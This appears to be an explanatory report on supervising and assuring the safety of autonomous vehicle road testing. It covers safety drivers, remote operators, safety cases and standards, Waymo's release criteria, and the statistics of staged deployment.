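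**A second person** can watch the road and make it harder for the safety driver to ignore it. Uber brought back two-person crews when it resumed testing in December 2018, and the NTSB welcomed the change. The evidence is mostly indirect, but a colleague would almost certainly object to a driver watching television for 39 minutes. A second person who independently caught three-quarters of the failures that the safety driver missed would prevent three-quarters of the remaining crashes. In practice, both people may come to trust the software or distract each other by talking, and the second person needs time to warn the driver.

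**Gaze monitoring** uses a camera and software to detect when the safety driver looks away. Uber's new system sounded a chime after several seconds and sent a report to a manager, who reviewed the video. During the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. An alarm could have interrupted her several times. But the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track were looking straight ahead, so gaze monitoring would not have detected a problem.

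**Planted faults** are errors that a company introduces on purpose to see whether the safety driver catches them. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans so that screeners see threats more often than real ones occur. The 1993 finding that people monitored an inconsistent system better than a consistent one gives some indirect support for planted faults, but it doesn't prove they would work in a test car.

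Planting faults on a closed course would also help a company estimate how many failures its safety drivers miss. To show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 1 in 50, the company would need to see them correct about 150 failures without missing any. At one dangerous failure per 10,000 miles, that would take 1.5 million miles of ordinary testing, but the company could plant 150 faults on a closed course in a few weeks. To establish the 1-in-10,000 miss rate in the first example, it would need about 30,000 faults, so nobody should accept such a low figure without extraordinary evidence.

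It is hard to make a planted fault realistic without putting anyone in danger. A false steering command on a public road could cause the crash the safety driver is there to prevent. On a closed course, safety drivers know they are being tested and will probably be more alert than usual. One compromise is to show a harmless error on a screen during ordinary driving and time the response, but this measures attention to the screen as much as to the road.

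Companies can also weaken supervision by counting disengagements against an ADS. Koopman warns that safety drivers may then hesitate to take over in an uncertain situation, so that the numbers look better. A company should want them to intervene early, even if many interventions turn out to be unnecessary.

### Supervising from outside the driver's seat

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* compares a safety driver with an adult who accompanies a teenage learner. The comparison also helps in judging supervisors who sit elsewhere. A driving instructor in the passenger seat can see most of what the learner sees, and often has a brake pedal and can reach the wheel.

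Tesla's safety monitors sat in the front passenger seat in Austin but in the driver's seat in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Klender in *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*. A monitor without a steering wheel or pedals may be able to order the car to stop, but cannot steer it around a hazard or drive it off a railway crossing. Stopping would have been enough in the Tempe crash, but in July 2025 a monitor in Austin could not get a stopped car to move. A remote operator took over, drove it over a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

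Tesla took the safety monitors out of some of its Austin cars, and *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes a passenger's video of staff following in other vehicles. Staff in a following car may see a robotaxi drifting out of its lane, but the robotaxi can block their view of a child in front of it. Traffic lights or other cars can also separate the two vehicles. Unless the staff have a reliable remote brake, they can only observe a failure and help afterwards.

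A remote operator relies on cameras and a mobile connection. If the video and the returning command take half a second in total, a car at 45 mph travels 33 feet in that time, not counting the operator's own reaction time. The connection may also slow down or fail. Cameras can leave blind spots and make distances hard to judge, and the operator cannot feel the car begin to skid.

An operator watching several cars also needs time to understand what is happening in one of them, as a speaker says in Embedded Online Conference's *Truths and Myths about Automated Vehicle Safety*. Remote help can free a stuck car, but a person who has only just joined cannot rescue a moving car from danger. The ADS has to keep a moving car safe by itself.

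One remote supervisor could be available to 47 vehicles in 99.9999% of cases, according to a model of motorway merging reported by MIT News. This assumes that 30% of the cars on the road are automated and cooperate with one another. Without cooperation, availability fell below 99%. Even an available supervisor might not understand the situation or respond in time.

Tesla's crash reports give some evidence of how remote driving works in practice. By October 2026, they included five collisions after a remote operator had taken control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. In August, one operator hit a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph and another hit a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph. The other three collisions were with a tree stump, a construction barrier (at 9 mph) and a metal fence.

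A car moving at 1 mph travels only about nine inches during a half-second delay, so delay alone probably does not explain the slowest collisions. The remote operators may have been unable to judge how much space they had, but the cars were also in tight places where a driver on board might have scraped something. Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators take control, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rate.

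Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that these interventions cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have a Level 4 system. That does not follow from the interventions alone, because a person may move a Level 4 vehicle once it has reached a minimal risk condition by itself. The interventions would be stronger evidence against the claim if remote operators were preventing crashes while the cars were moving.

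Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff offer suggestions, which the ADS can accept or reject, and that it had not used remote control to drive its cars. Trained employees can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph with the steering fixed, but Waymo said it had used this tool only in training. This arrangement reduces the harm from a slow connection or an operator's mistake. It also means that remote staff will not correct a dangerous failure in time, so Waymo needs enough evidence about the ADS itself before it removes the safety driver.

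Tesla has expanded quickly without monitors in its cars. In September 2026 it announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By mid-October the total was more than 3.11 million miles since January, with no injuries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. By late November the federal regulator had 43 robotaxi crash reports on file, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph. These figures are encouraging for low-speed driving in a restricted area, but they are not evidence about how the cars would perform on motorways.

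Tesla still uses human test drivers for its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, in places where it lacks permission to run without them. These prototypes have steering wheels. AutoGuide found four crashes involving them in September 2026, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia and two others that caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld its descriptions of all four, so the public cannot tell whether the automated driving system failed, the test driver missed a failure or another road user was at fault. Tesla's figure of 3.11 million injury-free miles excludes these prototypes and the robotaxis that carry safety monitors.

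## What does a safety case for road testing have to show?

A safe test needs more than an attentive safety driver. The car has to respond when the driver takes over, the street has to leave the driver room to make a correction, and somebody has to check what each software update changes. In a safety case, the company explains how these precautions together make the test safe and gives evidence that each one works.

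Safety cases come from older industries. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, trace the term to rules for British chemical plants in the 1980s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the method as an alternative to rule-based regulation. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics blamed that kind of regulation for not making developers assess their own systems thoroughly. The method suits self-driving vehicles because nobody can yet write a complete set of rules for the vehicles, but it relies heavily on the quality of the company's reasoning and on whoever checks it.

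### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could prove false, such as "the safety driver can stop the vehicle in time". Evidence is a factual record, such as the results of braking tests. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is enough to justify the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety cases for Britain's defence research laboratory, point out that a claim like "the system is adequately safe" is usually too vague for evidence to support directly. Whoever writes the safety case has to divide it into claims narrow enough to check.

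Many authors draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each shape a fixed meaning:

| Shape | GSN name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Goal | A claim |
| Parallelogram | Strategy | The way the author divides a claim into smaller ones |
| Circle | Solution | A piece of evidence |
| Rounded rectangle | Context | Information that fixes what a claim means, such as a map of the test area |
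| Small diamond under a goal | Undeveloped goal | A claim that the author has not yet supported |

The main claim is at the top and the evidence is at the bottom. A reader who doubts a claim can follow the lines down to see what supports it, and a branch that does not end in a circle is unfinished.

GSN makes missing evidence easy to spot, but weak evidence looks the same as strong evidence. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a guide for people who review self-driving trials in Britain, includes a sample tree in which two evidence circles support the claim that the safety driver can mitigate risks. One is for general training and the other is for training on the specific vehicle. The branch looks complete, but Uber had also trained the safety driver in the Tempe crash, so a reviewer who checked only that every branch ended in a circle would miss the weakness. Elsewhere in the guide,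 Zenzic tells reviewers to ask for proof that drivers can intervene reliably.

Wagner and Carlan explain that safety case arguments are usually inductive, so even in a good tree, the evidence gives some grounds for believing the claim but does not guarantee it.

### A test programme and a finished product

A company that tests with a safety driver should assume that its ADS is defective, and its safety case has to show that people will be acceptably safe anyway. The safety case for a finished product has to show that any remaining defects are too rare or too minor to create an unreasonable risk, because nobody will be there to correct them.

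Zenzic divides the safety case for a trial into three parts. The operational part covers the route, the safety driver and other road users. The system part covers the vehicle and its software, and the security part covers hackers and anyone else who might interfere with them. Most early trials rely on the operational part. For the system part, they mainly need to show that the safety driver can take control using the overrides, which are the pedals, steering wheel or cut-out button. Engineers can show this with ordinary methods, by working out what would happen if each component failed and then testing the real controls.

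Three of Zenzic's examples show how much the requirements can change:

- An early prototype moves slowly around a proving ground. The safety case may need little more than a risk assessment and a description of how staff will do the work.
- A more developed ADS carries passengers through a busy town with a safety driver. The company has to provide much more detail about the route and the driver, but evidence that the ADS performs well may be unnecessary.
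- The same vehicle makes the same trip with a remote operator who can only order an emergency stop. The company now needs an extremely detailed case for the ADS, the communications link and its security.

The second example requires too little evidence. The company can assume that the ADS will fail, but it still needs evidence from simulation and closed courses that a person will be able to correct its failures.

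Evidence for one kind of case also does not automatically support the other. A hundred thousand supervised miles without a crash support the claim that the test is safe, but they are much weaker evidence of how the ADS would drive unsupervised.

### A safety case for ten cars

Suppose a company wants to test ten cars on a few city streets, at up to 25 mph, in daylight and dry weather. Each car will carry a safety driver and an engineer. The top claim of its safety case is that testing in this area adds no unreasonable risk.

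The company first has to define "unreasonable" risk. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), the British specification known as PAS 1881, includes two conditions. The test must not present any unreasonable risk, and the company must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every available precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company must meet both conditions, because it could take every precaution the second requires and still run a dangerous test.

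An average can also hide a danger to one group. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore separates "global" criteria, which apply to the vehicle's overall risk, from criteria for particular scenarios. The ten-car company might promise to cause no more injuries per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, and to add no risk for pedestrians at crossings. Without the second promise, it could offset extra injuries to pedestrians with fewer rear-end collisions.

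Six claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Area: the streets contain only hazards that the car and crew can handle | Site visits, crash records and advice from the road authority | A school on the route lets children out during testing hours, and nobody had planned for it |
| Vehicle: the crew can always stop the car or take control | Failure analysis and track tests of the brakes, steering and cut-out button | The ADS keeps steering after the driver presses the button |
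| Supervisor: the safety driver corrects dangerous failures in time | Responses to planted faults, and gaze records from road tests | Video shows a driver watching a phone |
| Software changes: no update reaches the road before staff have checked its effects | A log of changes that matches the version in every car | One car is running a version that nobody assessed |
| Incident response: the company stops testing after a serious warning and helps anyone at the scene | Rehearsals with the emergency services, and records of earlier stoppages | Testing continues unchanged on the morning after a near miss |
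| Management: managers find and correct weaknesses in the other five areas | Audits, staff reports and proof that managers acted on them | Managers remove the second crew member without assessing the risk |

The claims about the area and the supervisor depend on each other. *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020), the first edition of PAS 1881, describes a trial in which the team deliberately caused faults on a closed course and measured how far the car moved sideways before the safety driver corrected it. The team then compared this distance with the space available on real roads.

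The ten-car company could do the same. If it deliberately introduces 50 steering faults at 25 mph and the worst one moves the car 0.8 metres sideways, a street that leaves only 0.6 metres between the car and oncoming traffic is unsuitable, however good the driver is. The company could remove that street from the route, have the safety driver steer there, or have the road kept clear of oncoming vehicles.

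A gap of 0.9 metres on a street may not be enough, even though the car moved no more than 0.8 metres in any of the 50 tests, because a later fault could carry it further. If the next response comes from the same distribution as the first 50, each of the 51 is equally likely to be the largest, so the next fault has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of carrying the car further than 0.8 metres. The chance is probably higher on a real street because drivers on a closed course expect trouble. The company needs more tests or a wider margin before it can treat that street as acceptable.

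A software update can invalidate this evidence even if the driver and the street stay the same. Suppose engineers let the ADS turn the steering wheel faster so that it can avoid cyclists. A steering error will now carry the car further before the driver reacts, so the company has to repeat the planted-fault tests. Zenzic suggests that staff first decide whether a change could affect safety and, if it could, assess its impact, plan how to monitor it and get approval before making it. In one trial that Fowler describes, the team also repeated tests the vehicle had already passed, in case a correction had broken something else.

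The company should decide in advance which incidents will stop the test. In Zenzic's sample scheme, a single fault code goes to a periodic review and a repeated one pauses the trial. A collision, or a near miss that could have hurt someone, stops it. The scheme also lists the return of control to the safety driver, known as a disengagement, as a reason to pause. A company that paused for every disengagement could hardly test, and its safety drivers might hesitate to take over. It would do better to pause only for disengagements that prevented a likely crash or that nobody can explain.

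The claim about management needs evidence of a working safety management system. Such a system usually has a policy that makes named people responsible, a process for finding and reducing risks, checks that the precautions work, and training that encourages staff to report problems. A manual is weak evidence that the system works. A record showing that a manager shortened shifts after a safety driver complained of fatigue would be better evidence.

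The top claim can be false even if all six supporting claims are true. Birch, Blackburn and colleagues give two reasons in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a paper from the automotive software consortium MISRA. Parts that are safe separately may interact badly, and one organisation may rely on a false assumption about another. For example, the ten-car company might expect the road authority to warn it about roadworks, while the authority expects the company to look them up. Birch and colleagues note that no single organisation is responsible for checking that such assumptions match. The company should write down each assumption and ask the other organisation to confirm it.

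### What the standards cover

No single standard covers the whole safety argument. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the three main ISO documents deal with different reasons why a vehicle might be dangerous.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a radar that stops working. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle will be in situations where that harm could occur, and whether people could act to avoid it. The combined rating determines how rigorously they must design and test the parts involved.

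ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the task. In the Tempe crash, for example, no hardware had failed, but the software misinterpreted what the sensors detected.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both of these to artificial intelligence. One question for a system that learns to recognise people is whether its training data include enough pedestrians pushing bicycles.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083. UL 4600, the better known of the two, is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, and Wagner and Carlan compare its prompts to the question "Have you considered this?" Developers can choose their own methods but must explain how they dealt with each topic.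 UL 4600 assumes that nobody is supervising the driving, so a company with safety drivers can use it to look for gaps but needs something else to support its claim about the supervisor.

PAS 1881 fits road testing more closely. Fowler's 2020 edition required a company to describe its vehicles, routes, earlier tests and emergency plans, and to show that safety drivers had enough time to respond. It also required the company to publish a version of the safety case for trials in public places. According to BSI, the 2026 edition adds requirements for route assessments, override controls and safety management systems. The AI Standards Hub explains that a companion document, PAS 1884, covers how companies select, train and monitor safety operators.

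The new PAS 1881 applies only when someone inside the vehicle is watching continuously and can intervene immediately. The 2020 edition also covered remote operators, provided the company could show that they had at least as much awareness and control as an alert driver in the vehicle. A company moving to driverless testing, when it has the most to prove, must therefore find other guidance.

Zenzic's guide is for the people who receive these safety cases, including road authorities, landowners and insurers. They may know little about the technology, so the guide tells them to "accept" a trial if the company has shown due diligence, and not to certify it as safe. Legal responsibility stays with the company. This approach is realistic for a landowner, but several organisations can accept a safety case without anyone checking the technical evidence in detail.

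| Document | Edition | Use in a test with a safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in the vehicle, including its overrides |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Situations that the ADS handles badly without a fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Components that use artificial intelligence |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | A checklist for the later move to unsupervised driving |
| PAS 1881 | Third, 2026 | The main operational safety case |
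| Zenzic reviewers' guide | 2021 | Review by road authorities, landowners and insurers |

The Zenzic guide refers to the 2020 edition of PAS 1881, so reviewers should check the newer requirements separately.

### What Uber, Aurora and Waymo published

Uber's self-driving division published a safety case framework in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) after the Tempe crash. Aurora bought the division in 2021 and released a similar framework later that year. Both rest on five claims: the vehicle drives proficiently, it fails safely, the company keeps improving it, it is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

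A framework is a template for a safety case, and the company does not publish most of the evidence. For example, an outsider can see that the company intends to show its safety drivers are competent, but not how many faults deliberately introduced to test them the drivers missed.

| Company | Top claim | What outsiders can see | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads | The claims, with little of the evidence | Advice from an outside safety board |
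| Aurora | Its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads | The claims and summary reports | Advice from an outside safety board |
| Waymo | Its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk | Methods and crash data, but not the full safety case | An audit of its safety case programme |

Waymo organises its claims in plain-language tables instead of a GSN tree. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), the company identifies hazards, sets a criterion for accepting each risk and then assesses whether the criteria and the supporting evidence are credible. It treats the results as predictions until deployment. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company then checks whether the vehicles perform as well as it expected when it approved them. Treating the results as predictions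 is sensible because it gives the company a definite way to find out if it was wrong.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. EVMagz reported that the auditors used an industry guide to assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, a standard for structured assurance arguments. The audit is a stronger check than advice from a board, but it covered how Waymo builds and reviews its safety cases. Auditors can approve a good process without confirming every claim it produces. Within months, Waymo's cars were driving into closed construction zones on freeways.

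### How a safety case can mislead

The people who write a safety case usually want the test to go ahead, so they may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it is not. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recently completed safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the fire hazard.

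One remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as video of a safety driver using a phone. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim. For example, if the company told its drivers when to expect planted faults, their quick responses are poor evidence of how they would react to an unexpected fault. The claim might still be true, but to support it the company would have to repeat the test without warning the drivers.

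The authors can record each defeater in the tree and explain how they resolved it. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. They held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. A company could give this job to a team whose pay and deadlines do not depend on the test starting. It should also keep the defeaters it could not resolve in the safety case, because reviewers most need to see those.

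A well-organized document can also hide weak evidence. Zenzic's sample risk assessment rates a collision with a pedestrian as "unlikely" and lists four precautions, including a "fully tested ADS". If the ADS were fully tested, the company would have much less reason to run the trial. The entry also doesn't show how much each precaution reduces the risk. A reviewer should ask which of the four would have to fail before somebody was hurt, and what the company knows about how often each one fails.

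Numbers can create the same false confidence if the company has not recorded enough detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor, a program that checks the planned driving and decides whether to intervene. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the company logs only the total number of failures, the assessor cannot tell whether the monitor tends to intervene needlessly or to miss real dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even a cautious analysis of such data can dangerously overstate the software's reliability. The company needs to decide before the test what to record, because it may not be able to recover missing details later.

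A more basic problem for outsiders is that they rarely see the evidence. According to Zenzic, the public version of a trial's safety case is meant to explain the trial and reassure people, and reviewers do not have to check it. Even the reviewers may receive a shortened version of the full document. Companies have some good reasons for withholding details, including security and trade secrets, but residents cannot judge a test from the public summary.

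An independent assessor with access to everything can best check a safety case, although the company usually chooses and pays the assessor. The assessor could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing a short report that lists the software version, the test area, the evidence examined and the problems still unresolved. Such a report would reveal few trade secrets and would be far more useful than an announcement that the company had passed.

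### Keeping the safety case up to date

A safety case that is correct when approved can be wrong a month later because the software has changed, a new school has opened, or safety drivers have got used to a car that seldom makes mistakes. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. According to Wagner and Carlan, companies generally collect ordinary evidence before an assessment to support a claim, and use SPIs to detect when the claim might have become false.

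Lagging safety performance indicators (SPIs) count harm or near misses, such as crashes and traffic violations. They measure safety outcomes directly, but a small test fleet may run for months before it records enough events to draw conclusions. Leading SPIs measure problems that tend to come before those events, such as sensor faults or late responses by safety drivers. They give an earlier warning only if they predict crashes, which the company has to check by comparing the two types as its data grow.

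Choosing the threshold involves a compromise. Suppose the ten-car company claims that its safety drivers correct 98% of planted faults in time, and it plants 100 faults on a closed course every month. It decides to stop road testing if drivers are late six or more times:

| True share of late responses | Chance of reaching the threshold in a month |
|---|---|
| 2%, as claimed | About 2% |
| 5% | 38% |
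| 10% | 94% |

The company will rarely stop without good reason, and it will almost certainly notice if drivers become five times worse. But in any one month it will probably miss a rise to 5%, which means two and a half times as many uncorrected failures. A threshold of four would catch this smaller decline more often but cause more false alarms. Pooling several months of results would also help, but the company would take longer to react.

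An SPI is useful only if somebody acts on it. Uber had the video it needed for an SPI on distraction, but managers seldom watched it. Wagner and Carlan say that a violation should start a process that may include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause and correct either the system or the argument. The company should set this rule before testing starts, when nobody is under pressure to meet a deadline. It should also record every change to a threshold, since managers could otherwise keep a failing claim by relaxing its threshold.

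### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is very little direct evidence that they do. Most of the support comes from expert judgement and accident investigations, and some of the experts have a commercial interest. Wagner and Carlan worked for Edge Case Research, which helps companies develop safety cases. Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, was at the same company, as UL notes.

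A fair comparison would be difficult. Serious crashes are too rare in test programmes to show a difference quickly, and companies that write thorough safety cases may be more careful in other ways. Industries have also tended to introduce safety cases along with new regulators and stricter inspections, so a fall in accidents could have several causes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. The Nimrod crash supports that criticism, but it involved only one safety case, which was very poor.

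Researchers could test part of the process without waiting for crashes. They could plant errors in realistic safety cases and measure how many the reviewers find, with and without a GSN tree or a search for defeaters. This would show whether either method helps people notice mistakes, which it has to do to prevent accidents.

Until there are better studies, a road authority can look at what the company changed because of its safety case. The company probably took the analysis seriously if it removed a narrow street from its route, delayed a software release or added a second crew member as a result. If it changed nothing, the authority should ask whether the company had decided to go ahead before it wrote the safety case.

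## How much safe driving justifies the next stage?

A safety case for ten supervised cars does not justify running a hundred, or removing the safety drivers from the ten. Companies usually make such changes through staged deployment, in which they widen operation step by step and make each step conditional on evidence from the last. Deciding how much evidence is enough is hard because serious crashes are rare. A dangerous car can easily finish a short stage without one, and a stage long enough to reveal the danger also exposes the public to it.

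### Waymo's stages

Waymo's expansion into San Diego in 2026 followed the usual order. The company began testing there with a safety driver early in the year and announced driverless rides for its employees in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026). It began gradually admitting members of the public on 2 September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and opened the service to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

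The employee stage therefore lasted about eight weeks, and the stage for selected riders another six. That second stage lasted much longer in San Antonio. Silicon Valley Daily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo invited its first riders there in February, but the company did not open the service to everyone until the same day in October.

To prepare for these rides in Denver, Waymo spent several months mapping roads, training the ADS, building a local team and talking to residents, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*.

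Starting with employees as passengers makes sense because they know the service is new and can report odd behaviour directly to the engineers. But a cyclist in the next lane faces the same risk per mile whether the passenger is an employee or a member of the public. Other road users are safer during this stage only because the cars drive fewer miles, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Waymo would not say how many employees it had in Denver.

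Waymo returns to an earlier stage when it introduces new hardware. In July 2026, with thousands of its older cars already driverless, it began testing its ADS in the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a safety driver. The stages can also overlap. For an earlier expansion into downtown Phoenix, Waymo planned to carry employees while a driver was still on board, then a group of "Trusted Testers" and then the public, according to The Robot Report.

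### What Waymo checks before a release

Waymo published its release criteria in 2025. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve, which make the company's 2020 framework more specific:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether staff have identified the hazards and reduced those above a set level of risk |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
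| Verification and validation | Whether the ADS passes a test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic |
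| Rules of the road | How often the ADS obeys the rules that apply |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often staff still discover new situations of this kind |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
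| Field safety | Whether monitoring of the running service finds new hazards |

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

When Waymo approves a release, it also decides which conditions the ADS may drive in, how quickly to spread the software across the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles among cities. It might assign fewer miles to a city with more uncertain weather. A mileage cap is sensible because it limits the harm if the approval turns out to be wrong.

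The specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release.

Waymo publishes no numerical targets, arguing that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see that Waymo predicts its collision rate, but not what rate would have stopped a release. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. But the company is still checking itself, because its own Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

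Koopman (2025) also objects to the standard, arguing that acceptable safety should require more than the absence of "unreasonable risk". Food can contain no poison and still be unfit to eat, and in Koopman's view a car that meets the standard is merely not dangerous enough to recall.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Waymo's process ends with the company making a judgement based on many kinds of evidence. Statisticians have tried to calculate how much one kind, a record of driving without a mishap, adds to what the company already knew.

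In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior belief about how often the vehicle fails and updates it with driving results. When there have been few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that prior. Nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, so assessors often choose a prior that is mathematically convenient, which can make them more confident than the evidence justifies.

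Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only beliefs the assessor can justify, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is below a certain figure. Many prior distributions are consistent with such a belief, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to fatal crashes. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, from simulation and engineering evidence, that a vehicle's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% on a vehicle only just worse than human drivers, since that is the hardest bad vehicle to detect. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the good vehicle, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A record with no deaths must therefore be about 2.1 times as likely for the good vehicle as for the bad one, which takes 69 million miles.

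That is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires. But an assessor with only 10% prior confidence would need 476 million miles. CBI therefore requires fewer miles than their method when there is good evidence from before the road test, and more when that evidence is missing.

By the same formula, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the assessor's original belief allowed for a vehicle that almost never kills anyone, and a death makes it very unlikely that this is such a vehicle.

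### Bootstrapping from one stage to the next

Even 69 million miles is too far for a small test fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) therefore has a more modest goal than estimating the vehicle's long-run failure rate. It calculates how likely the vehicle is to complete the next stretch of driving without a mishap. If the vehicle succeeds, its longer record supports a longer next stretch. This process is the "bootstrapping" in the title.

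Let t be the prior confidence that the vehicle is practically free of fatal faults, n the clean miles driven so far and m the miles ahead. If the vehicle does have such faults, let q be its unknown chance of a mishap in each mile. Then the chance of no mishap in the next m miles is at least

the minimum over q of [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)^n]

The denominator is the probability of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the probability of that record followed by m more clean miles. Taking the minimum over q removes the need to guess how bad a faulty vehicle would be.

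Suppose t is 0.9, the fleet has driven a million clean miles and the company wants to drive another million. The least favourable value of q is about one mishap in 1.4 million miles. If q were much higher, a faulty vehicle would almost certainly have had a mishap already, and if it were much lower, the vehicle would probably survive the next million miles too. At the least favourable rate, a faulty vehicle has a 49% chance of completing its first million miles cleanly, so the clean record reduces the probability that the vehicle is faulty from 10% to about 5.1%. A faulty vehicle would then have a 51% chance of a mishap in the next million miles. The overall risk of a mishap is therefore 5.1% times 51%, or 2.6%, which leaves a 0.974 chance of no mishap.

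| Miles ahead | Minimum chance of no mishap, if t = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| n/10 | 0.996 |
| n | 0.974 |
| 5n | 0.94 |

The last figure matches the one that Bishop and colleagues give for the same case.

The result depends only on t and the ratio of m to n, so for a given t, a thousand clean miles support the next thousand exactly as well as a million support the next million. The choice of t matters a great deal. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the lower bound on the chance of driving another n miles cleanly from 0.974 to 0.83.

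Short stages can give a false sense of security. Dividing the next million miles into ten stages does not by itself change the chance of a mishap, but it lets the company stop after the first mishap or an earlier warning.

A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles built for a restricted site, such as a mine, that run for two years without a mishap. With t = 0.92 and a required confidence of 95%, this record justifies another 600 vehicle-months of operation, five times the amount completed. That allowance would last the five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if the company added ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the allowance above 15 months throughout.

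For a fleet that grows at a constant rate from nothing, an allowance of k times the past operation lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the fleet has been running. When k is 10, this is 2.32. (The 2021 draft, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, gave 3.58, which the authors later corrected.)

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The company can justify its value of t with evidence from before the road test.
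- Every mile carries the same chance of a mishap, independently of the others.
- Neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes.
- There has been no mishap so far.

A single mishap proves that the vehicle is not free of faults, so t falls to zero and the guarantee disappears. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in an early test, when an acceptable vehicle should have no serious crashes. But such a guarantee is no use for a fleet of thousands, which will eventually have serious crashes however good the vehicles are.

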